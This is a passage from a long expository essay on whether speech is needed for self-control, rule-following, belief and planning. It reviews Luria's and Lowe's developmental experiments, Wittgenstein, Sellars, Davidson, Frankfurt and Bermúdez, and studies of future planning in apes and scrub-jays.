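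They did think that speech transforms human thinking once the two combine. Vygotsky (1934) wrote in *Thinking and Speech*, another translation of the same book, that thought is "not expressed but completed in the word". A person who puts a vague idea into a sentence has to divide it into parts and relate them, which changes the idea. This is a constitutive claim about verbal thinking. A chimpanzee that solves a problem with a stick does not refute it, since Vygotsky never said that the chimpanzee was thinking verbally.

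### Luria's rubber bulb

In lectures published in English in 1961, Luria described experiments in which a child held a rubber bulb and had to squeeze it when a light came on. By having the child speak, he could separate the effect of the child's own words from that of an adult's instruction, and see whether either could stop a movement as well as start one.

Children between about one and a half and two who were told to squeeze when the light came on tended to squeeze at once instead of waiting. If a child was already squeezing, telling him to stop often made him squeeze harder. At this age, an adult's words could therefore start an action but could not reliably delay or stop it.

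At three or four, children could wait for the light but kept squeezing between flashes. Luria had them say "Go!" each time the light appeared, and their squeezes became more orderly. When he then asked for two squeezes, children who said "Go! Go!" squeezed twice, but those who said that they would squeeze twice often gave one long squeeze. When he told them to squeeze for one colour of light but not another, saying "don't squeeze" at the second colour tended to make them squeeze. Luria concluded that speech at this age acted as a burst of activity that set off another, whatever the words meant.

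By Luria's account, the meaning of a child's words began to control his actions between the ages of about four and a half and five and a half. A child who said "don't squeeze" now held still. Soon afterwards he no longer needed to say it aloud, and Luria took this to mean that inner speech was now controlling the action.

If Luria was right, a child can say the right words for a year or more before their meaning controls what he does. Addressing a symbol to oneself and understanding it well enough to obey it would then be separate achievements. But Jarvis (1968) and Miller, Shelton and Flavell (1970) compared children who spoke during similar tasks with children who stayed silent, and neither study found the age-related effects of self-instruction that Luria had described.

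These failures are evidence mainly against Luria's claim that a child's own speech first drives and later restrains his movements. They do not cast doubt on the broader observation that children get much better between two and six at starting and stopping on request. This improvement could come from a maturing ability to inhibit movement, with children able to follow their own spoken instructions only after that ability develops.

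Later work on timing also found a mismatch between what children said and what they did. Lejeune and Richelle (1990), in *Timing Behavior and Development*, review experiments in which children had to wait a set time between presses of a button. Children of four and a half did better when an adult told them to wait, and could also tell themselves "I must wait". But most of the youngest could not explain the rules of the game, even when their behaviour fitted the rules. In the terms used here, their behaviour was rule-conforming but did not show that they were following a rule.

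### Skinner and the verbal community

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner reached a similar conclusion about awareness in a different way. He studied how the consequences of behaviour change it, mostly in rats and pigeons, and he treated speech as another kind of behaviour. Other people reinforce a child's words by responding in ways that make him more likely to use them again. He learns to say "dog" when a dog is present because people respond well when he does.

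People also ask children what they are doing, what they did and what they want, and respond to the answers. Skinner thought that this is how people learn to notice their own behaviour at all. In "The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms" (1945, reprinted in *Cumulative Record*), he held that they do so "only after society has reinforced verbal responses" about it. He made the same claim in *Verbal Behavior*, writing that the individual becomes "conscious" only through the gradual growth of a verbal community.

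Describing a pain is harder to teach than describing a dog, because the teacher cannot feel the pain. A parent can see the scraped knee and supply the word "hurt", but has to guess what the child feels. Skinner accepted that people therefore know their inner world less precisely than the world outside, as the introduction to the extended edition of his *Verbal Behavior* (1957) explains. The introduction also describes how a speaker becomes his own listener. For example, someone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name may recite the alphabet until the sound of a letter brings it back. This is a very simple reflexive use of symbols, because he says something to himself in order to change what he does next.

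Skinner's claim is about reflective awareness, not experience, since he allowed that there are private stimuli. Even so, he moves quickly from how people learn to report their behaviour to what awareness of behaviour is. A child can learn to report that he is squeezing a bulb only if something about squeezing already affects him differently from not squeezing. Skinner would reply that this sensitivity is not yet awareness. That is a decision about how to use the word, and someone who thinks the child was already dimly aware of squeezing has no reason to accept it.

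Skinner also distinguished two ways behaviour can come to suit its circumstances. Contingency-shaped behaviour is formed by its own past consequences. Rule-governed behaviour is controlled by a description of those consequences, which may come from someone else or from the person himself. In the kettle example, the woman's abstinence from late coffee is rule-governed because she stops when she reads her slip. It would have been contingency-shaped if bad nights alone had gradually put her off.

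Rule-governed behaviour in this sense requires less than rule-following, since the woman does not have to regard a late cup as a lapse. The distinction still leads to a prediction. If adult humans govern themselves by descriptions and other animals cannot, the same pattern of rewards should produce different behaviour in adult humans and animals, and infants who cannot yet talk should behave like the animals.

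### Waiting for the end of the interval

Psychologists tested this prediction with the fixed-interval schedule, which rewards the first response after a set time has passed. On a 60-second schedule, a rat's lever presses have no effect for a minute after it receives a food pellet. The first press after that delivers another pellet and restarts the clock. The rat can earn about ten pellets in ten minutes, whether it makes ten well-timed presses or six hundred at a rate of one per second.

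Most species pace themselves after a few hours on the schedule, according to the memorial article *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour*, although the schedule does not require it. The animal typically pauses after each reward and then responds faster and faster until the next one. If the experimenter lengthens the interval, the animal pauses for longer.

Adult humans usually behave differently. Lejeune and Richelle describe some who respond at a high, constant rate throughout, even when the interval changes, and others who wait and respond once or a few times near the end. Asked afterwards, people tend to describe a rule that matches what they did. Instructions also have a strong effect. In 1967 Lippman and Meyer produced high rates in one group of adults and low rates in another by telling them different things about the task, while a group given minimal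 instructions showed both patterns.

A mistaken rule is unusually easy to keep on a fixed-interval schedule. Someone who believes he must press quickly still gets his reward on time, and nothing shows him that most of his presses were wasted. On a schedule that rewards only presses made after a long enough gap, he loses the reward if he hurries. Lejeune and Richelle report that adults on such schedules soon notice the required delay and usually count it out. Their behaviour then looks much more like an animal's, although they are following a rule.

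In 1979 the psychologist C. Fergus Lowe proposed that self-directed speech explains why people and animals behave differently on these schedules. According to the thesis *Verbal control of human operant behaviour* (Bentall, 1983), Lowe used Vygotsky's theory to predict that infants without speech would behave like animals. In *The role of verbal behavior in human learning*, Lowe, Beasty and Bentall (1983) tested two infants, aged nine and ten months, who could get music or food by touching a cylinder after an interval of 10 to 50 seconds had passed. Both infants paused after a reward and then touched the cylinder at an increasing rate, and they paused longer when the interval was longer.

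Bentall, Lowe and Beasty (1985), in *The Role of Verbal Behavior in Human Learning*, then compared four age groups on intervals of 10 to 70 seconds.

| Age group | Behaviour on the schedule |
|---|---|
| Infants who could not yet talk | A pause followed by faster and faster responding, as in other animals |
| 2½ to 4 years | A mixture, with some features of both younger and older children |
| 5 to 6½ years | The high-rate or low-rate pattern of adults |
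| 7½ to 9 years | The high-rate or low-rate pattern of adults |

Older children who showed the low-rate pattern said that the reward depended on time, and the experimenters saw some of them counting before they responded. In his thesis Bentall also studied how instructions and self-instructions affected children aged two and a half to nine. He concluded that words control this kind of behaviour only weakly between the ages of about two and five, and that older children behave like adults. This agrees roughly with Luria's timetable.

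### Whether speech explains the difference

These results fit the view that speech changes how people respond to rewards, but they come from only two infants, and later experiments with more infants made the evidence less clear. In *Fixed-interval performance and self-control in infants*, Darcheville, Rivière and Wearden (1993) trained 26 infants aged 3 to 23 months on intervals of 10 to 80 seconds. Touching a lit place on a screen produced 20 seconds of cartoon. *Rapid timing of transitions in inter-reinforcement interval duration in infants*, a later analysis of infants on intervals in the same range, reports that they paused for a long time and in most intervals responded only once, when the reward was due.

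That closely resembles the low-rate pattern that Lowe and his colleagues had attributed to verbal rules. Infants of this age could hardly have been telling themselves to wait for the end of the interval. Like animals, they also began to wait longer during the first session after the interval lengthened. An experimenter therefore cannot conclude from a single well-timed response that words produced it.

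Rat-like pressing is also weak evidence that a person is not using speech to control their behaviour. Lejeune and Richelle describe an experiment by Lowe in which each press briefly lit a clock showing the time since the last reward. Adults paused and then pressed faster and faster, as rats do. Lejeune and Richelle suggest that the clock removed the need for people to time the interval silently and suppressed their own interpretations. But a person who understood the schedule perfectly might behave in the same way, because they would check the clock more often as the reward came closer, much as people waiting for a train check their watches.

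Age also complicates the comparison, because nine-year-olds have not only more language than infants but also better memories, more control over their movements, and years of experience playing games with rules. Age affects performance on these schedules even in animals that never learn to talk. In one experiment that Lejeune and Richelle report, rats aged 20 days, 3 months and 24 months worked on a 60-second interval, and the youngest learned the pause-and-accelerate pattern fastest. Lejeune and Richelle doubt that this reflects a basic difference in how the rats measure time, but the result still shows that a difference between age groups need not come from language.

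The rewards also differ, because a rat or a baby stops to eat, whereas an adult who earns points can keep pressing. Some researchers gave adults very few instructions and rewards that they had to stop to consume, but this only sometimes made them respond like animals. Previous experience matters too. Adults whom Weiner had first rewarded for pressing either quickly or slowly kept pressing at that speed on a fixed interval. Lejeune and Richelle thought that the development of timing parallels that of language, but they warned that appealing to language in general explains nothing until experiments isolate the factors at work.

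Comparing similar adults under different conditions avoids the problem of age. In a 1988 experiment that Lejeune and Richelle recount, Bailey and Lowe told adults to earn points by working at a computer keyboard, but the keyboard had no effect. Instead, moving their swivel chairs earned points on a fixed-interval schedule. The adults typed in a disorderly way, while their chair movements showed the pause and burst of responding typical of animals. Afterwards they could not say what had earned the points.

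The chair experiment is better evidence for Lowe's view than the comparison with infants, because these adults had language and still behaved like animals when they had no correct rule to apply. It also shows that rewards can organise behaviour in people who cannot describe it. It is less clear whether those people were unaware of what they were doing, because the experimenters asked for a description and so would have missed any awareness that a person could not put into words. Skinner would have said that there is no such awareness, but the experiment does not establish this.

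Another way to interfere with self-instruction is to have people say something else aloud during the task. Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, gave 40 students three schedules in which each press of the space bar cost one point and had a one in 10, one in 30 or one in 60 chance of winning 60 points. Half the students also had to count backwards aloud in sevens from a five-digit number.

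Students who pressed without counting slowed down as the chance of winning fell. This made sense, because a press gained them five points on average at one in 10, one point at one in 30 and nothing at one in 60. Students who counted pressed fastest at one in 30, as animals tend to do on such schedules. In two further experiments, Reed found that counting also made people resemble animals on schedules that depended on time, though the intervals in those schedules varied.

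Subtracting sevens may have silenced the students' instructions to themselves, but it also takes up memory and attention. Reed notes that such tasks reduce the resources people have for tracking how their actions are related to the results. Reed's results therefore show that people need some limited mental resource to respond as adults usually do, but they do not show whether that resource is speech. A fairer test would add a group doing an equally demanding task without words, a control that researchers have used in studies of other adult tasks.

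The best evidence that words themselves contribute comes from tasks in which people describe time in words. Pouthas and her colleagues (1990), whose work Lejeune and Richelle also review, rewarded children of four and a half, seven and eleven for holding down a button for a required time. They questioned some children about the requirement after every press and others only at the end. The children questioned after every press did better overall, and only their performance improved with age. But the questions may have helped simply by drawing the children's attention to time.

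The children's statements were related to how accurately they pressed only at age eleven. Many younger children said something like "I must press the button", with no mention of how long, and then held it for the right time. They cannot have got the timing from that rule, but they may have had a better one that they did not report. Pouthas herself cautioned that a mismatch between what children say and what they do does not rule out control by rules.

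Counting is a clearer case. In studies compared by Lejeune and Richelle, when adults produced short intervals of a given length without counting, the spread of their attempts was 10 to 15 per cent of the average. When Wearden asked people to count, the spread fell from about 9 per cent at 2 seconds to about 5 per cent at 8 seconds, and stayed there at 16 and 32. For pigeons waiting between visits to a perch, it was 20 to 30 per cent. All of them could time an interval, but the people who counted did it much more precisely, as the instrumental version of the claim predicts. This does not support the constitutive version.

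Darcheville and his colleagues also tested whether waiting for something better requires words, by offering their infants a choice between 20 seconds of cartoon after half a second and 40 seconds of cartoon after a delay of 40 seconds. Some of the infants chose the longer cartoon, so they put up with the delay without being able to tell themselves that it would be worth it. Psychologists call this choice self-control, but the infants had learned about both options through repeated training, and rewards could have shaped the preference directly. Their choices therefore count against the idea that a child must talk to itself to wait, but it remains uncertain whether any of them pictured the longer cartoon before choosing it.

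## Rules, beliefs and self-evaluation in philosophy, from the 1940s

The experiments on timing did not settle how much people's instructions to themselves contribute to what they do. In the 1940s and 1950s, the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian who taught at Cambridge, and Wilfrid Sellars, an American, found a reason to think that such instructions could not fully explain what people do, however well people obeyed them. Both noticed that anyone who obeys a sentence has to know how to apply it, and that this knowledge cannot always come from another sentence.

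### A rule for applying the rule

Suppose a friend offers decaffeinated coffee at five o'clock to the woman who wrote "no coffee after four". Her slip does not mention decaf. She could write a second slip to cover it, but she might then have to decide whether coffee ice cream counts, or which country's four o'clock matters when she flies abroad. Each new slip settles a case she has thought of, but she can misapply it just as she could misapply the first. If following a rule always meant obeying a statement of it, she would need a further statement about how to apply each one, without end, and could never follow the rule.

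In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write number series and passed every test up to 1000. His teacher orders him to go on adding 2, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He apparently took the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, with a bigger step for each further thousand. Repeating the old examples won't help, because they fit his version too. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally looks in the direction from fingertip to wrist when another person points.

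It makes no difference if the instruction is silent. Wittgenstein argued that if the pupil relied on intuition as an inner voice to tell him what comes next at each step, he would still have to know how to obey it, and it could mislead him as easily as guide him. This is awkward for any theory that people follow rules by talking to themselves.

In 1954, Sellars set out a related regress for the seemingly plausible view that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about that word, so a learner can obey it only if she already understands a language for talking about words. To learn that language, she would have to obey rules in yet another language, and so nobody could begin. Wittgenstein's problem would remain even for someone who had begun, since she would still have to apply what she had learned to new cases.

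### Wittgenstein's appeal to practice

Wittgenstein argued that if someone can reinterpret a rule to fit any action, she can also reinterpret it to conflict with any action, and then "fitting" and "conflicting" mean nothing. He did not conclude that rules determine nothing, but blamed the assumption that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. In his view there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and it shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it.

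A walker who reaches a signpost normally turns the way it points. She has learned to react this way, but for Wittgenstein that explains only how she came to do it. She counts as going by the sign because people regularly use signposts, as a custom. For the same reason, he denied that there could have been only one occasion in history on which somebody obeyed a rule. If anyone kept asking the walker why she turned left, she would soon run out of reasons and go on turning left without them. He also insisted that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, so a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1004 after 1000 may think he is obeying the rule when he isn't.

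Scholars disagree about how much theory Wittgenstein's remarks on rules contain. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that Wittgenstein had discovered a sceptical paradox, in which no fact about a person settles which rule she is following. On Kripke's reading, talk of rules makes sense only because a community accepts some answers and rejects others. Johannessen recounts that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke with surprising fervour, charging that he had overlooked the second part of §201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein attributes the paradox to a misunderstanding. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the passage undermines itself, so readers should not extract any definite theory from it.

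The dispute between Kripke and his critics matters less for self-instruction than it might seem. If Kripke is right, a rule-follower needs other people, but they could accept or reject what she does without speaking. If his critics are right, she still needs a settled way of acting that is not another sentence.

### How a child learns "hot"

Sellars wanted to explain how that settled way of acting could amount to more than habit. In "Language, Rules and Behavior" (1949), he held that people use words as they do because of the rules of their language, and do not merely conform to them. But if this means that speakers obey statements of the rules, the regress starts again. In 1954 he therefore described a kind of behaviour between merely conforming to rules and obeying statements of them, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. His example was the dance of a bee returning from a clover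 field. The bee does not intend the dance as a whole, but its turns and wiggles fit together as they do because the pattern helped earlier bees to survive.

When people learn to speak, teachers take over the role of natural selection. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars explains the idea through reinforcement. Behaviour has a pattern because reinforcement has favoured what fits the pattern and eliminated what doesn't, whether or not the creature intended to produce the pattern.

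A girl of eighteen months is learning the word "hot". At first she says it about anything in the kitchen that makes her father jump, and sometimes about the fridge. He says "yes, hot!" at the oven and "no, that's cold" at the fridge, and he lets her feel the warmth coming off a mug. After some weeks she says "hot" mostly about hot things. Sellars called this step from the world to a word a language-entry transition. She also learns to pull her hand back when somebody says "hot", a language-departure transition, and to go from "hot" to "wait", a move within the language.

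The girl's father has a rule in mind, but she does not, and she lacks the words to state it. Sellars later explained the difference by separating rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. If it doesn't, a repairer ought to fix it, but the clock itself is not obeying a rule. Similarly, the father obeys a rule about teaching, and the girl comes to speak as she ought to without obeying a rule herself.

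A few months later the girl reaches for the oven, says "hot" and stops. This is a reflexive use of a symbol, and the word stops her only because she already responds correctly to it. Later she says the bath is hot, puts her hand in and says "no, cold". She is treating her own use of the word as a mistake, which is good evidence that she is following a rule. Auerbach takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality. This claim fits the girl's first weeks, when her behaviour merely conforms to her father's rule, better than the moment when she corrects herself.

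Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what his moves and transitions are. In the girl's case, reinforcement explains why she says "hot" of ovens, but it is less clear why saying it of a fridge would be wrong and not just unusual. One answer is that it would violate her father's standards. But he learned those from his own parents, and somebody must once have treated a use of a word as wrong without having had a teacher. Presumably people first corrected one another without words, by frowning and refusing to cooperate, long before anyone could state a rule.

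### What survives the regress

The regress refutes the simplest constitutive version of the claim, that following a rule always consists in stating the rule to oneself. Some competence has to come before self-instruction. The girl had to respond correctly to "hot" before she could use the word to stop herself, and the older children who counted their way through Lowe's fixed intervals had to be able to go from "seven" to "eight" without instructing themselves to do so.

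Someone who wants to keep a constitutive version can say that rule-following requires language as a background, though not a sentence for each step. Wittgenstein offers some support for this when he compares a word to a brake-lever, which is a brake-lever only while it is connected to the rest of the mechanism. On this view, the girl's "hot" is an attempt to get something right only because she lives among people who talk about right and wrong. The regress does not arise on this view, since nobody has to consult the background before acting. But the view needs an argument that the background must be verbal. In *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher whose pupil lacks the words "same" and "regular" gives him examples, shows agreement, rejection or encouragement, and can use a gesture to tell him to go on in the same way.

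Wittgenstein accepted that people give themselves orders. He imagined a tribe who talk only to themselves as they go about their activities, and he thought an explorer who learned to translate their speech could predict their actions from the resolutions he overheard. He also imagined people whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions, though their actions become confused if someone gags them. He refused to call those sounds a language. This second case is a reason for caution about experiments that stop people from talking to themselves, such as Reed's counting task. Even if the counting had interfered only with speech, that speech might have helped without instructing anyone, as humming helps someone keep time.

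### The dog and tomorrow's beating

Wittgenstein also made remarks about dogs that seem to deny them thoughts about the future. In *Philosophical Investigations* he observes that people say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow. Elsewhere he grants that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. He adds that only those who have mastered a language can hope.

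Wittgenstein's remark about the beating concerns what people say, and there are two possible explanations for why they don't add "tomorrow". A dog might cower in the same way whichever day it feared, so an observer would have no grounds for mentioning one. In that case the limit is on what people can attribute to the dog. Or the dog may be unable to have the thought. The remark about the master's return sounds more like a claim about the dog's abilities, since Wittgenstein goes on to ask what the dog cannot do. But he then asks how he does it himself, and gives no answer.

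He would probably have rejected the choice between these explanations. He thought of hope as a pattern in a complicated way of living, and compared it to a concept for a feature of handwriting, which doesn't apply to beings that don't write. On this view, it is misleading to imagine a hidden hope that the dog either has or lacks. A realist like Carruthers, who takes thoughts to be inner causes of behaviour, will reply that people's difficulty in applying a word proves little about what happens in the dog.

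Even on Wittgenstein's terms, a creature may not need speech to show an intention or a fear about tomorrow. His example of the natural expression of an intention was a cat stalking a bird. Suppose a man beats his dog every Saturday and on no other day, and the dog starts dragging the stick into the garden on Friday evenings. If nothing else about Fridays could be prompting this, it would make sense to say that the dog fears being beaten "tomorrow". Dogs have far fewer ways than people who talk to show which day they have in mind, and we would have to observe dogs to find out whether they have any.

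### Davidson's argument from error

Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose argument about interpreting animals Carruthers criticised, gave another argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that relies less on what an observer can establish. He concluded that a creature without language has no beliefs at all, and developed the argument in "Rational Animals" (1982).

1. A creature can have intentions, fears or plans only if it has beliefs.
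2. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It can have the concept of belief only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken.
4. It can understand this only if it interprets the speech of others.

The link between planning and belief is plausible, because a squirrel that stored nuts to prepare for winter would have to believe something about winter. It is much harder to see why a believer must have the concept of belief. Davidson defended this claim with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. He took his surprise to involve noticing a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, which is a belief about a belief. He thought nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being capable of such surprise.

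This is a fair description of an adult who checks his pockets, but a creature may be able to replace a belief without thinking about the old one. The philosopher John Searle made this reply in "Animal Minds" (1994). His dog barks up a tree because it saw a cat run up there, then stops and runs to the neighbour's yard because the cat is there now. To do this, the dog has to register that the cat has moved, but not that its own belief has changed.

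Infants raise a similar problem. Psychologists have found that babies a few months old look longer at a solid object that seems to pass through another than at ordinary events. Davidson could answer that they are startled rather than surprised in his sense. But if the only difference is that a surprised person can report what she had expected, he is assuming the link with language that he wants to prove. He did have a reason to be cautious about attributing beliefs, since, as he pointed out, someone could explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. But a dog uses what it sees more flexibly than a missile does. After seeing the cat leave, it can stop guarding the tree, go round by the gate, or give up and come in for dinner. Experimenters can test for such flexibility even though the dog cannot talk.

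Critics have less reason to reject the connection between the concept of belief and the possibility of error. Someone who thought that beliefs were always true would not understand what a belief is. It is less clear whether only speech can teach this. Davidson held that two creatures have to react to the same object and to each other's reactions. When their reactions differ, they have an occasion to think that one of them is wrong about something independent of them both. He believed that they could do so only by communicating in language, but admitted in 1982 that he did not know how to show that there was no other way.

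In an experiment published in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants have some grasp of error before they speak fluently. Fifteen-month-old infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. The infants looked longer when she reached for the box that held the toy than when she reached for the one where she had left it, as if they had expected her to act on a false belief. Other laboratories have not consistently reproduced findings of this kind, and the infants may simply have expected people to search where they last saw something. Infants of that age also understand some words, so Davidson could say that they have begun to interpret speech.

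Another difficulty for Davidson's account of interpretation is that an interpreter who wonders what a speaker means already seems to have beliefs about her. Davidson accepted this and held that thought and language depend on each other, with neither coming first. A child would then have to acquire both together, and he later acknowledged that people have no good way to describe the stages between having no thoughts and having them. Gauker complains that Davidson's theory of meaning leaves the most basic kind of linguistic communication unexamined, and he traces this to Davidson's mistaken view that speakers do not need a common language. If Gauker is right, Davidson will struggle to explain how a child starts to take part in the communication that is supposed to give her beliefs.

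It is more plausible that a creature needs the concept of belief to question its own beliefs. Without that concept, Searle's dog can find out that the cat has gone, but it cannot ask whether it tends to trust its nose too much.

### Evaluating one's own desires

Frankfurt's 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", concerns reflection on desires. In his main example, two drug addicts crave the drug but also want to refrain from taking it. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to refrain, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels defeated by the craving. The other addict does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and counted all non-human animals and very young children as wantons too.

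The wanton lacks second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire should lead to action. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them, and still want it never to affect what he does.

Frankfurt said that no other animal appears capable of this, but he did not say that it requires words. A creature does need some way to distinguish its desire from the thing it desires. A man who is giving up smoking may take a longer way home to avoid a tobacconist because he does not want his craving to make him smoke. A rat may also avoid a place where it once ate something that made it ill, but it needs only an aversion to the place. An observer who saw only the two detours could not tell which involved a desire about a desire. The smoker, unlike the rat, can explain why he took his. This supports the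 evidential version of the claim, but it doesn't show that a wordless creature must be a wanton.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire does not gain any special authority by being about another desire. Someone could have a passing wish to be greedier that does not represent what he stands for. Watson thought that self-government depends on what people value rather than what they merely want.

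Charles Taylor also thought that Frankfurt had left something out. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he distinguished weak evaluation, in which a person only weighs how much she wants each of two things, from strong evaluation, in which she judges some motives worthier than others. Someone choosing between two pastries evaluates weakly, and may be able to say only that one appeals to her more. If she refuses to act on an impulse because it would be cowardly, she evaluates strongly. Strong evaluation requires a vocabulary of contrasts, since she could not understand "cowardly" without some idea of what acting bravely would be.

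Taylor went further and held that putting a motive into words partly shapes it. A woman who has always thought of her feelings about her sister as justified anger may hear herself describe them as envy. If she accepts the description, she may become ashamed of the feeling and want to be rid of it, and it is then no longer quite the same feeling. This constitutive claim is convincing for such cases. But she must already have felt something like envy, or the word would not have been right. Taylor agreed that people can describe their motives badly, so he cannot have thought that words create them from nothing.

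What people tell themselves can also be a poor guide to the values they act on. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while telling himself that this is stealing and that he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is a good reason even though Huck can't state it. His case shows that a person can be moved by good reasons while judging himself wrongly in words. It does not show that a creature without language could evaluate its motives, since Huck has language. Taylor's argument makes language necessary for judging one's motives as petty or brave, but not for acting on what matters.

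### Bermúdez on thoughts about thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Thinking without Words* (2003) that only some kinds of thought depend on language. Unlike Davidson, he accepts that infants and many animals have beliefs and desires and can reason about how to get what they want, but he denies that they can think about thoughts.

Bermúdez argues that a creature can think about a thought only if it has the thought in mind in a form it can inspect. A hidden code in the brain would not be enough, because the thinker has no conscious access to it. The form must also show how the thought is put together, because someone who evaluates a thought has to see what follows from it and what would count against it. He considers maps, images and other models as well as sentences. An animal could use a mental map to find its way, but in his view a map does not display the structure on which logical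 inference depends. He concludes that only the sentences of a public language are both open to inspection and structured in the right way.

If Bermúdez is right, wordless creatures cannot have desires about their desires or beliefs about anyone's beliefs. They also cannot reason with "not" or "if" as people do, though they may have substitutes. For example, an animal might represent a gazelle's absence from a watering hole as the contrary of its presence, and learn that the gazelle is absent when a lion is there. If it then saw the lion, it could infer that the gazelle was absent without negating a thought. Such an animal could plan for tomorrow but could not ask whether its plan rested on a doubtful belief. Bermúdez therefore supports a constitutive version of the claim for one kind of reflective awareness and rejects it for planning.

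One objection to Bermúdez is that other formats can do what he reserves for sentences. Elisabeth Camp argues in "Thinking with Maps" (2007) that maps have parts that combine systematically and so support a good deal of inference. A walker can mark the difference between what she knows and what she only suspects by drawing a path she has used as a solid line and a doubtful one as a dotted line. Bermúdez could reply that she understands the dotted line because she can already think "I'm not sure about this". That may be how people come to understand it, but it would show only that they need language to learn the notation.

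In "In Defense of Wordless Thoughts about Thoughts" (2007), Robert Lurz argues that one can think about what someone believes without inspecting anything like a sentence, by representing the situation that person thinks is real. A man who thinks that his wife believes the bus has gone is thinking about her and the bus, and he need not think about a sentence. The argument is strongest for simple beliefs about visible things. It is harder to imagine how he could represent, without words, her belief that most buses are late.

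People also keep track of their own confidence without words. Someone trying to recall a name may feel that it is about to come and keep trying, or feel that it is hopeless and look it up. Some animals also decline tests that they are likely to fail. Bermúdez can answer that a feeling of uncertainty may affect what a creature does without being about any thought. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), Joëlle Proust similarly separates monitoring that relies on such feelings from judgements about one's mental states. A dog that hesitates between two doors may feel unsure without knowing which of its beliefs is in doubt, whereas a commuter can tell herself that she expects a six o'clock bus only because she read an old timetable.

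The feeling of uncertainty is therefore evidence against the claim that creatures without language have no access to how well they are thinking, but weaker evidence against Bermúdez. An animal would provide more direct evidence against him if it rechecked the one piece of information its choice depended on and ignored others it had learned just as recently and remembered no better.

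## Planning and self-monitoring in animals, from the 1990s

Mead held that a squirrel hides nuts without picturing the winter, and Wittgenstein doubted that a dog could fear a beating tomorrow, but neither tested an animal. In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis drew attention to an older idea that seemed easier to test. Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler had proposed that animals other than humans can act only on their current needs. On this view, a hungry animal will look for food, but one that has just eaten will do nothing about the hunger it will feel tomorrow.

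The idea doesn't mention language, but Mead's view would connect the two, since an animal without language could not indicate a future situation to itself and would have only its present drives to act on. The hypothesis to test is then that an animal without language can act only for present needs. A single such animal that planned for a later need would refute this hypothesis, along with the constitutive and developmental versions of the claim about planning.

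Animals often behave in ways that prepare for the future, but most of this behaviour has simpler explanations than planning. Scrub-jays are so inclined to hide things that they store stones when they have no food, so an experimenter has to show that the behaviour is more than instinct. The animal must also not already feel the need it is providing for, or it may just be acting on its current hunger. It should have no history of reward for the act either, because an animal that has often carried a stick to a feeder and eaten there may do so again out of habit.

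### Tools, pine nuts and tokens

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether apes would keep a tool until they could use it. According to Scientific American, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape handle suitable and unsuitable tools before it had to leave the room. An hour later the ape could return, but it could get the fruit only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back. The apes did this more often than a baseline would predict. They also succeeded after a 14-hour delay, and when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

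Mulcahy and Call also checked whether apes carried tools from habit or for fun. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, they repeatedly showed the apes grapes and then took the grapes away, so the apes had no reason to bring the tool. Two of the four apes in this test never brought it, and the other two seldom did. Braeuer (2015) adds that when no task was coming, apes did not carry the tool even if they got a reward for doing so.

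These controls make blind habit unlikely. They do less to rule out that the apes acted on a present need, since an ape that wants grapes in an hour probably also wants them now. Apes also don't always succeed at such tasks. Braeuer notes that in a 2008 experiment by Dufour and Sterck, chimpanzees did not save tokens they could have exchanged an hour later.

Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, separated present from future need more clearly. Each jay spent some mornings in a compartment where it always found breakfast and others in a compartment where it never did. The experimenters powdered the food during this training so that the birds could not store any. Then one evening the birds unexpectedly received whole pine nuts and had a place to hide them in each compartment. They stored about three times as many in the compartment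 where they had gone without breakfast.

Hunger that evening cannot by itself explain the difference, because a jay was equally hungry whichever compartment it used. Nobody had ever rewarded it for storing food in either. But the compartment without breakfast might have made the bird feel hungry by association and so prompted it to store more there. A second experiment addressed this possibility by providing breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays then buried peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment, as Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports.

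Bownds (2007), in *Planning for the future is not uniquely human, Scrub Jays do it!*, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the birds "spontaneously plan for tomorrow". But instinct could also explain the behavior. Nicola Clayton, one of the experimenters, told Live Science that the jays guard against shortages and vary their future diet. Jays could have evolved to do both without picturing tomorrow's breakfast, for example by preferring to store each food where they have not found it before.

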